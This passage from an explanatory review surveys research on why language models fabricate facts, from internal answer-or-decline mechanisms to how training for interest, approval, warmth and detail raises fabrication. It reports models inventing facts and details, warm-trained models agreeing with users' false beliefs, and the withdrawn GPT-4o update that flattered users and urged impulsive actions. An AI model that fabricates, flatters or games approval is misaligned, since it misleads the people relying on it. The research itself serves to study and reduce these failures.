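4. Haiku then had to supply a title, and a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess.

Haiku declined the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name did not activate the "known answer" features. When the researchers turned those features up, Haiku fabricated an answer about Batson. When they turned the features down far enough in the Karpathy question, Haiku declined. These effects in both directions are good evidence that the features affect whether Haiku answers.

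However, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the effects required very large changes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes.

The Karpathy example may help explain the gap between overviews and specific questions. If a model recognises a name, it has probably learned something true about that person, which may be enough for an overview. But recognition is a poor guide to whether it has learned the particular fact a user wants. A few dozen news stories might make Varnholt's name familiar without teaching the model when she was appointed. Neither study tested whether models fabricate more about such half-known people than about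 unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues left out names that fell between their two groups.

Not all models decline by default when a name is unfamiliar. Gemma 3 12B, for example, explained most of the invented terms in *PhantomBench*.

Models also fabricate answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 15 kinds of question about made-up people, such as which instrument someone played. The relation between a person and the answer is "linear" if one simple calculation turns the model's representation of the person into its representation of the answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models fabricated an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a calculation produces an answer for any name, even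 a made-up one, but they did not test this explanation directly.

A familiar name can also displace a rarer one. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), a prompt described Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. By the last layer, the model's activity had shifted towards Elon Musk, and the model gave Musk's name. It is unclear how common this is. In the larger test by Hu and colleagues, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

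### Answering or declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible opening a score. The researchers compared the best score for an opening that declines, such as "I don't know", with the best score for any other opening. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would decline or answer. The models were less inclined to answer unanswerable questions than answerable ones, so they distinguished the two to some extent. But they still favoured answering between 11% and 41% of the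 unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

To find which components determine whether the model answers or declines, the researchers attached a dial to each one. Training set the dials to improve this choice, while pushing them all towards "on" in one run and "off" in another. The components that mattered were those whose dials resisted the push, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

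The researchers then amplified each group. The table shows the averages for the ten models. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Those favouring declining | 19.7% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
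| Those favouring answering | 41.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% |

Amplifying the components that favour declining cut false answers by a third, but the models also declined more questions that they should have answered, so the total number of wrong decisions hardly changed. The models did not get better at telling which questions to answer and which to decline.

A separate classifier that read the same components raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and reduced the share of answerable questions declined to 12.7%. Judging by these figures, it would have let through about 25% of the unanswerable questions, a smaller improvement than amplification achieved, but without declining more answerable questions. The components therefore contained information that the models did not fully use when deciding whether to answer.

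When the researchers removed the components that favour answering, the models answered more often, so the two groups do not simply promote and suppress answers. The removed components also seem to help a model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The results from Nguyen and colleagues are more relevant to questions about things that do not exist, or to passages that do not contain the answer, than to a wrong year for a real event. Their study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Varnholt's appointment.

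### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A model may also give the wrong year despite having learned the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was not among them. They then compared how well the model's outputs and a probe of its internal activity ranked the answers.

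One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores for six answers from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Probability of the model writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.028 |
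| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, while the probe did so in all eight. Across all the questions and models, the probe's score on this measure was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method based on the model's outputs. The output-based methods included asking the model whether an answer was true.

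For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Asking the model those questions more times would be of little use.

Whether this counts as knowing the answer is debatable. The researchers supplied the right answer in these cases, and recognising an answer is easier than coming up with it. The probe was also trained on other questions with labelled answers, so it may have picked up general signs that an answer fits a question. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

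Rewording a prompt can also get a model to state a fact it seemed to lack. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B for the same facts in several ways. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. But when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

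The researchers translated the activity at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. At the best layer, the right answer ranked first about 78% of the time when the model answered correctly and 31% of the time when it failed. So in most failures, the model never retrieved the fact. In some, the right answer appeared in the middle layers but later layers suppressed it.

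Jiang and colleagues also sorted about 200 failures into wrong answers, uncertain replies and irrelevant text. The mix was almost the same whether the subject's Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views a year or more than a million, with 26 to 28 wrong answers in each of the four popularity groups. Less popular subjects had slightly more failures, but the link was weak. This is compatible with the stronger effects of rarity in other studies, because the researchers included only facts that the model could produce with at least one wording. They also counted uncertain replies as hallucinations, including the one about Barrow, although a user would see an abstention.

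### When the facts run out

A model that can't produce a fact may invent one, or it may repeat or rephrase what it has already said. In *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked models for more items than existed. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. The models usually listed correct answers first, then fabricated some, and finally repeated themselves. In longer prose, they often rephrased earlier statements without adding information before repeating them word for word.

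In the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same text, larger models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also fabricated more. When Ivgi and colleagues asked for lists about made-up subjects, such as comics by a nonexistent artist, the fabricated share rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Larger Pythia models also fabricated more in biographies of very obscure people.

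These results do not mean that the smaller models were more honest, because they also failed to abstain, repeating themselves where a larger model would have made something up. But a user can spot a repeated item at once and may not notice a fabricated one. Adding more randomness to the choice of words also reduced repetition and increased fabrication.

Asking for 25 items put unusual pressure on the models, but the pattern remained when the researchers left out the number. Repetitions fell from 16.4 per list in the smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in the larger ones, while fabrications rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Telling chat models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them fabricate more. Llama 3 70B partly departed from the general pattern because it often stopped early or changed the subject. It therefore gave fewer false items, but the items it gave were about as likely to be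 false.

### Whether current models work the same way

Most of these experiments used models that are small or several years old. They show that certain mechanisms can exist in a language model, but we can't infer from them how often those mechanisms cause errors in current chatbots. Even among the three similar-sized models in *Inside-Out*, the gap between internal and expressed knowledge ranged from 14% to 57%. Pythia models were not trained to abstain, so their fabrication rates are a particularly poor guide to current products. Developers of most leading models don't give outside researchers access to the models' internal activity, so those researchers have to study the models through their answers.

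In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

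The leading models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they did not reason first. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least viewed and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last row is calculated from the published gains.

| | Rare | Popular |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
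| Recalled with reasoning, of those stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Without reasoning, Gemini stored and recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to about 63%. For this model and these facts, most of the difference therefore came from recall, whereas older studies usually attributed errors on rare subjects to facts the model had never learned.

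The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model counted as having stored a fact after one success but counted as able to recall it only if it got all four questions right. They explain less of the difference between rare and popular facts, because both were tested the same way. Calderon and colleagues also warn that Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts. A date that appears in only three news stories may not be stored at all.

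Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models trained to reason had failed to recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the benefit came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Recalling related facts also helped. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but gave the right one after listing the earlier kings.

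The related facts that a model recalls while reasoning can also be fabricated. When all the facts in the reasoning were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answer, but a gap remained between attempts at the same question. Zhao and colleagues, in contrast, found that early mistakes in a biography barely affected the rest. The results may differ because facts recalled during reasoning all lead towards a single answer.

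Keeping only the attempts with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check those facts, and a chatbot with web search could look up the answer directly.

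## Training for interesting, engaging or approved answers

Post-training affects what a model does when it can't recall a fact. A popular explanation for fabrication is that companies train chatbots to be interesting, engaging or well liked. These are separate goals, and training for each can lead to different replies.

A chatbot trained to give interesting answers is rewarded for catching the reader's attention. Asked when Varnholt took over the flood agency, it might answer that she started in 2014, and invent a flood that had reached her own street days earlier. A chatbot trained to keep the user talking is rewarded when the user sends another message. The invented flood might prompt one, but so might a question such as "Are you preparing to meet her?", which requires no facts. Training for approval rewards replies that get votes, likes or high ratings. It can favour a false detail that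 people don't recognise as false, or agreement with something they already believe. Training for detail favours an invented year most directly, because "I don't know" contains no detail.

These incentives depend on how often people notice errors. Suppose raters give 8 points to an answer with a year, 4 to "I don't know", and 1 to a year they notice is wrong. A made-up year then scores higher on average than an abstention unless raters catch at least 57% of the errors. Unlike on a test scored by accuracy, a guess can score well here just by looking right. Few raters would check a date for someone as obscure as Varnholt, so the incentive to make one up could be strongest for the people models have the least information about.

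### LaMDA and the rating for interest

Google was rating chatbot replies for interest before ChatGPT existed. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters, designed for open-ended conversation. They treated making replies interesting as a separate aim from getting the user to continue the conversation.

The ratings were meant to keep dull replies from scoring well. In an earlier test, people judged whether a chatbot's reply made sense in context. GenericBot, a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", scored 70%, more than some large chatbots. The developers of Meena, a previous Google chatbot, therefore added a rating for specificity, and the LaMDA team later added one for interest.

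Raters marked a reply as specific if it related closely to what the other person had said. For example, "That's nice" didn't count as a specific response to "I love tennis", but a reply that mentioned Roger Federer did. Raters marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful.

Factual accuracy was a small part of these ratings. Raters were instructed to reject a reply as not making sense if it seemed factually wrong, but to judge this by common sense, and the instructions included no step for looking anything up. A rater would probably notice a claim that Paris is in Spain but miss a wrong year for Varnholt's appointment.

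The team trained LaMDA to predict the ratings. It then generated several candidate replies to each message, removed those it predicted to be unsafe, and ranked the rest by this score:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. The team gave sensibleness three times the weight because this worked well across its measures. The table applies the formula to three replies about Varnholt, using made-up probabilities.

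| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "She took over in 2017." (correct) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.85 |
| "She took over in 2014, days after a flood reached her own street." (invented) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 4.35 |

The invented reply scores highest even though the formula gives most weight to sensibleness. It would outscore the correct reply unless its predicted chance of making sense fell below 73%, and "I don't know" unless that chance fell below 45%. The team also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 conversation turns from a pool of 2.5 million, then trained LaMDA on them. The ratings therefore influenced both which replies LaMDA generated and which one it sent.

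One of the researchers asked LaMDA about Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. Its draft answer praised her work and said she had inspired the Spanish artist Joan Miró. But according to Thoppilan and colleagues, Miró worked from 1918 until the late 1960s, while Gascoigne held no solo exhibition before the early 1970s.

The final system checked drafts with a search tool before replying. It searched for the two artists together, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with the sourced fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The new remark was at least as interesting as the false one. A model can earn a reward for being interesting without inventing anything if it has a suitable fact available.

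The Miró remark doesn't show that the ratings caused fabrication, because the researchers did not compare it with a draft from a model trained without those ratings. Their broader results suggest the opposite, since training for quality and safety raised the largest model's groundedness (the share of its factual replies that a known source supported) before the team added search. They report a notable increase on every measure at this stage but give no figure for groundedness. After they trained the model to use search, groundedness reached 73.2%.

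Rejecting replies that seemed wrong may have helped, and so may the safety rules, which covered some kinds of misinformation. But the team introduced all these changes together and compared the result with a model that had only been pretrained. To isolate the effect of the interest rating, the team would have needed to repeat the training without it. The groundedness measure also left out claims about people the public would not recognise, so an invented detail about an obscure person might not have counted.

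### Approval from simulated audiences and Reddit users

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly on an audience's preferences. Two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote social media posts about news articles, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, who read pairs of posts and chose which one to like.

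The researchers tried two training methods. One trained the model on the posts that most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the posts. Afterwards, the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether new posts contained numbers that were not in the article. For example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, but a post from a trained model gave the number as 80.

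The table shows the percentage of posts with such numbers. El and Zou ran the experiment with two audiences, one defined by short character biographies and the other by details such as age and income.

| Model and audience | Before training | Trained on preferred posts | Also trained on the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
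| Qwen, demographic details | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic details | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The study's best-known result is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, which its abstract reports as 188.6% more disinformation. In a test set of 1,024 articles, that is about 49 posts instead of 17. But the rate rose in only three of the eight comparisons and fell in the other five, including all four with Llama. The audience preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's in all eight, so Llama's posts became more popular while adding fewer unsupported numbers.

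Some of these differences may be due to chance. The audience can't affect an untrained model, yet the starting rates in the two experiments differed by one percentage point for Qwen and nearly two for Llama. Qwen's largest increase is harder to attribute to chance than most of the other changes.

The check also missed invented names and quotations, and it would have flagged a correct number that the model remembered from elsewhere. Because the models had the article in front of them, the results measure how often they distorted a source rather than how often they failed to recall a fact. The audience saw only the posts, so it could not reward the more accurate one. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalise fabrications.

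The same study found a more consistent effect in sales pitches, where the share flagged as misleading rose in all eight comparisons, usually by about half a percentage point or less. One trained model added a plausible detail that made the product sound better, describing a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" although the product description did not mention silicone. When people compared pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama, they chose the trained version's 56% of the time.

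Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used approval from real people. They trained a small model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which ones would be popular. A comment counted as popular if it scored at least 40% as high as the comment it answered. They then used the model's predictions as the reward for training six other models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters.

All six models became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, when they were trained on ordinary chat data. Llama 8B's score fell from −23.0 to −36.2 (higher is better). When the models were trained on Reddit conversations with the same reward, scores fell for three models but rose for the three Pythia models. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model's score rose from −23.2 to −5.4.

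These TruthfulQA scores did not fall consistently in every condition, although the abstract states that factuality did. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell in all 12 comparisons, but usually by no more than one percentage point. The Pythia results are hard to interpret because those models did no better than guessing on MMLU even before training.

TruthfulQA also measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, which is a different failure from inventing a date. A reward based on popularity might well encourage models to repeat misconceptions, but it is less clear why it would make them invent the year of Varnholt's appointment. Training for approval also didn't always make the models more agreeable, since five of the six were less likely to go along with a user's views after training on ordinary chat data.

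### Warm replies and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training a model to sound friendly is another way to make it well liked. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and factual content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

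All five models became less accurate. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, after adjustment for differences between models and tests. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on quiz questions from TriviaQA.

The study's design makes warmth a likely cause of the decline in accuracy. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on new replies did not by itself produce the consistent decline seen in the warm models. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may also have differed in ways other than warmth.

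The warm models gave shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, so extra detail can't explain their errors. Even after adjustment for length, warmth raised error rates by 7.0 points. Four of the five models kept roughly the same scores on MMLU and on a test of mathematical reasoning, which suggests that training changed their way of answering more than their underlying knowledge.

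Warm models were especially likely to be wrong when the user was upset or had stated a false belief. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 percentage points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

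Agreeing with a user's false belief is called sycophancy. It can make the user more confident in a mistake, but the false claim comes from the user, not the model. Someone who only asks when Varnholt took over has given the model no belief to agree with, but if they add "I think it was 2014", a sycophantic model may confirm the wrong year.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. It released an update to the GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

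Part of the problem was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the release, but OpenAI released it after users responded well to the new version in trials.

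Accounts of flattery and validation by ChatGPT show that a large company's training for approval can produce a model that tells people what they want to hear. They are weaker evidence about fabrication because they include no count of invented facts. Thumbs-up ratings measure whether a user liked one reply, not whether the user kept talking. OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

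### Longer and more detailed answers

Rewards that favour detail are more directly linked to fabrication. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied the two usual steps of post-training in Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on replies written by people. They then had it rate several of its own answers to each request by how well they followed the request, and trained it to favour the highest-rated ones. It tended to rate long, detailed answers higher.

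After the second step, the model beat its earlier version in 73% of comparisons on a general instruction-following test. Its biographies were 22% longer, and its answers to general factual requests were 64% longer. When asked to name famous actors who started on Broadway, the earlier version only listed names, but the new one added details about each actor.

The table shows how many right and wrong facts an average answer contained before and after the second step. The general requests are the factual ones from the instruction test, and the mixed requests come from several other collections. The last column is calculated from the changes in right and wrong facts.

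| Request | Right facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision | Share of the net added facts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% | 70% |
| General requests | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% | 47% |
| Mixed requests | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% | 13% |

Users got more right facts and more wrong ones on all three kinds of request. For biographies, about seven in ten of the added facts were wrong. On general requests, roughly half of the added facts were right, and factual precision improved. On mixed requests, precision fell slightly even though most of the added facts were right. This could happen because the researchers calculated precision for each answer and then took the average, so short answers counted as much as long ones.

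The difference between biographies and general requests fits the argument that a model runs out of reliable facts sooner on some subjects than on others. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model trained to favour helpful answers wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the earlier version wrote a relatively short one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, every version gave a detailed, mostly correct answer. These are only two examples, and the study doesn't report separate error rates for well-known and obscure people.

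Good examples can also teach a model to give more detail than it can support. In a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues used a search tool to produce biographies with a factual precision of 55%, compared with 39% for those the model wrote from memory. They then trained the model to prefer the search-based biographies to its own. Without the search tool, the trained model's precision fell to 24%, and its biographies contained an average of 34.9 wrong facts.

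The training had rewarded the model for writing as if it had looked things up. When the researchers instead chose both the good and bad examples from the model's own biographies, based on accuracy, precision was 42%. Examples therefore need to be accurate and to contain facts the model has learned. Replies written by human experts can cause the same problem.

Llama 2 is an old model, and companies now use different training methods. The researchers also evaluated the answers with automated tools. But a reward for helpfulness, without any aim of making the model entertaining, was enough to produce more false facts when the judge favoured detail.

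### Rewarding factual accuracy

Developers can counter this by rewarding accuracy as well. Lin and colleagues split each answer into separate facts and checked them with a retrieval system. They trained the model to favour answers with a larger share of correct facts. The next table compares this reward with the one for helpfulness. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a general judge preferred the model to the one trained for helpfulness alone.

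| Reward | Win rate | Biographies: right and wrong facts | General requests: right and wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 50.0% | 24.6 and 35.0 | 22.9 and 34.6 |
| Factuality | 40.8% | 19.8 and 23.9 | 17.5 and 19.0 |
| Both | 51.7% | 23.7 and 30.3 | 23.1 and 28.7 |
| Both, after factuality-aware first step | 51.2% | 25.9 and 28.5 | 24.1 and 25.5 |

Rewarding factuality alone reduced errors the most, but the answers contained fewer correct facts and the judge preferred them less often. Combining the two rewards removed some errors without lowering the win rate.

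The method in the last row also changes the first step of training. For factual requests, the researchers replaced the human replies with ones generated by the pretrained model, which were less likely to contain facts it had not learned. The results show that a model can make fewer errors and be just as well liked. Compared with training for helpfulness alone, the full method reduced wrong facts by 19% in biographies and 26% in answers to general requests, and slightly increased the number of right ones.

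Huang and Chen's FACTALIGN, also from 2024, gives feedback on individual sentences as well as on the whole answer. If one sentence in a good overview is false, training can discourage that sentence without discouraging the rest. Huang and Chen found that models trained this way could give more information without losing factual precision.

Later methods, such as those in *Factuality on Demand* and *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, train models to leave out doubtful claims, which can make their answers much shorter. A reward based only on the share of correct facts can also encourage shorter answers.

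Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding helpfulness as well. They also discarded training pairs in which the more factual answer differed greatly from the other in helpfulness.

### When the requested fact is missing

Rewarding a model for interesting or detailed answers may affect overviews and specific questions differently. In an overview, the model can earn the reward with true facts, as LaMDA did when it replaced the claim about Miró with one about flower arrangement. But a model that does not know when Varnholt took over can abstain, give a vague answer or invent a year, and only the invented year looks like a complete answer.

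This is a reason to expect more harm on specific questions, but the experiments hardly test it. Most of them looked instead at LaMDA's conversations, distorted news articles, popular misconceptions or long biographies. No research team rewarded a model for keeping the user talking, so the results don't show whether that kind of engagement increases fabrication.

The warmth study comes closest to testing specific factual questions, because one of its four tests, TriviaQA, consists of short questions with one correct answer. The error rate on TriviaQA rose by 4.9 percentage points, which shows that training for a friendlier style can make models worse at supplying a particular fact. But this was the smallest increase among the four tests, so the study gives no sign that such training affects these questions more than others. TriviaQA also covers many well-known subjects, and the reported error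 rates do not separate invented answers from other mistakes.

The preference training that Lin and colleagues studied is more relevant to obscure people, but their prompt, "Tell me a bio of", lets the model choose what to include. Many of the extra errors were details that nobody had specifically requested. The same preference for detail might make a model less likely to abstain on a direct question, though their biography test could not show this.

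Researchers could directly test the effect of rewarding interest, approval, detail or continued conversation. For each reward, they would train one copy of the same model with it and another copy on similar material without it. They would then ask every copy for overviews of the same people and for specific facts about them, counting abstentions separately from wrong answers. If a reward increased fabrication only on the specific facts, it would widen the gap in reliability between overviews and specific questions.

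Rewards for factuality need the same test, because a model that learns to leave doubtful facts out of a biography may not learn to abstain when a user asks for one of them.
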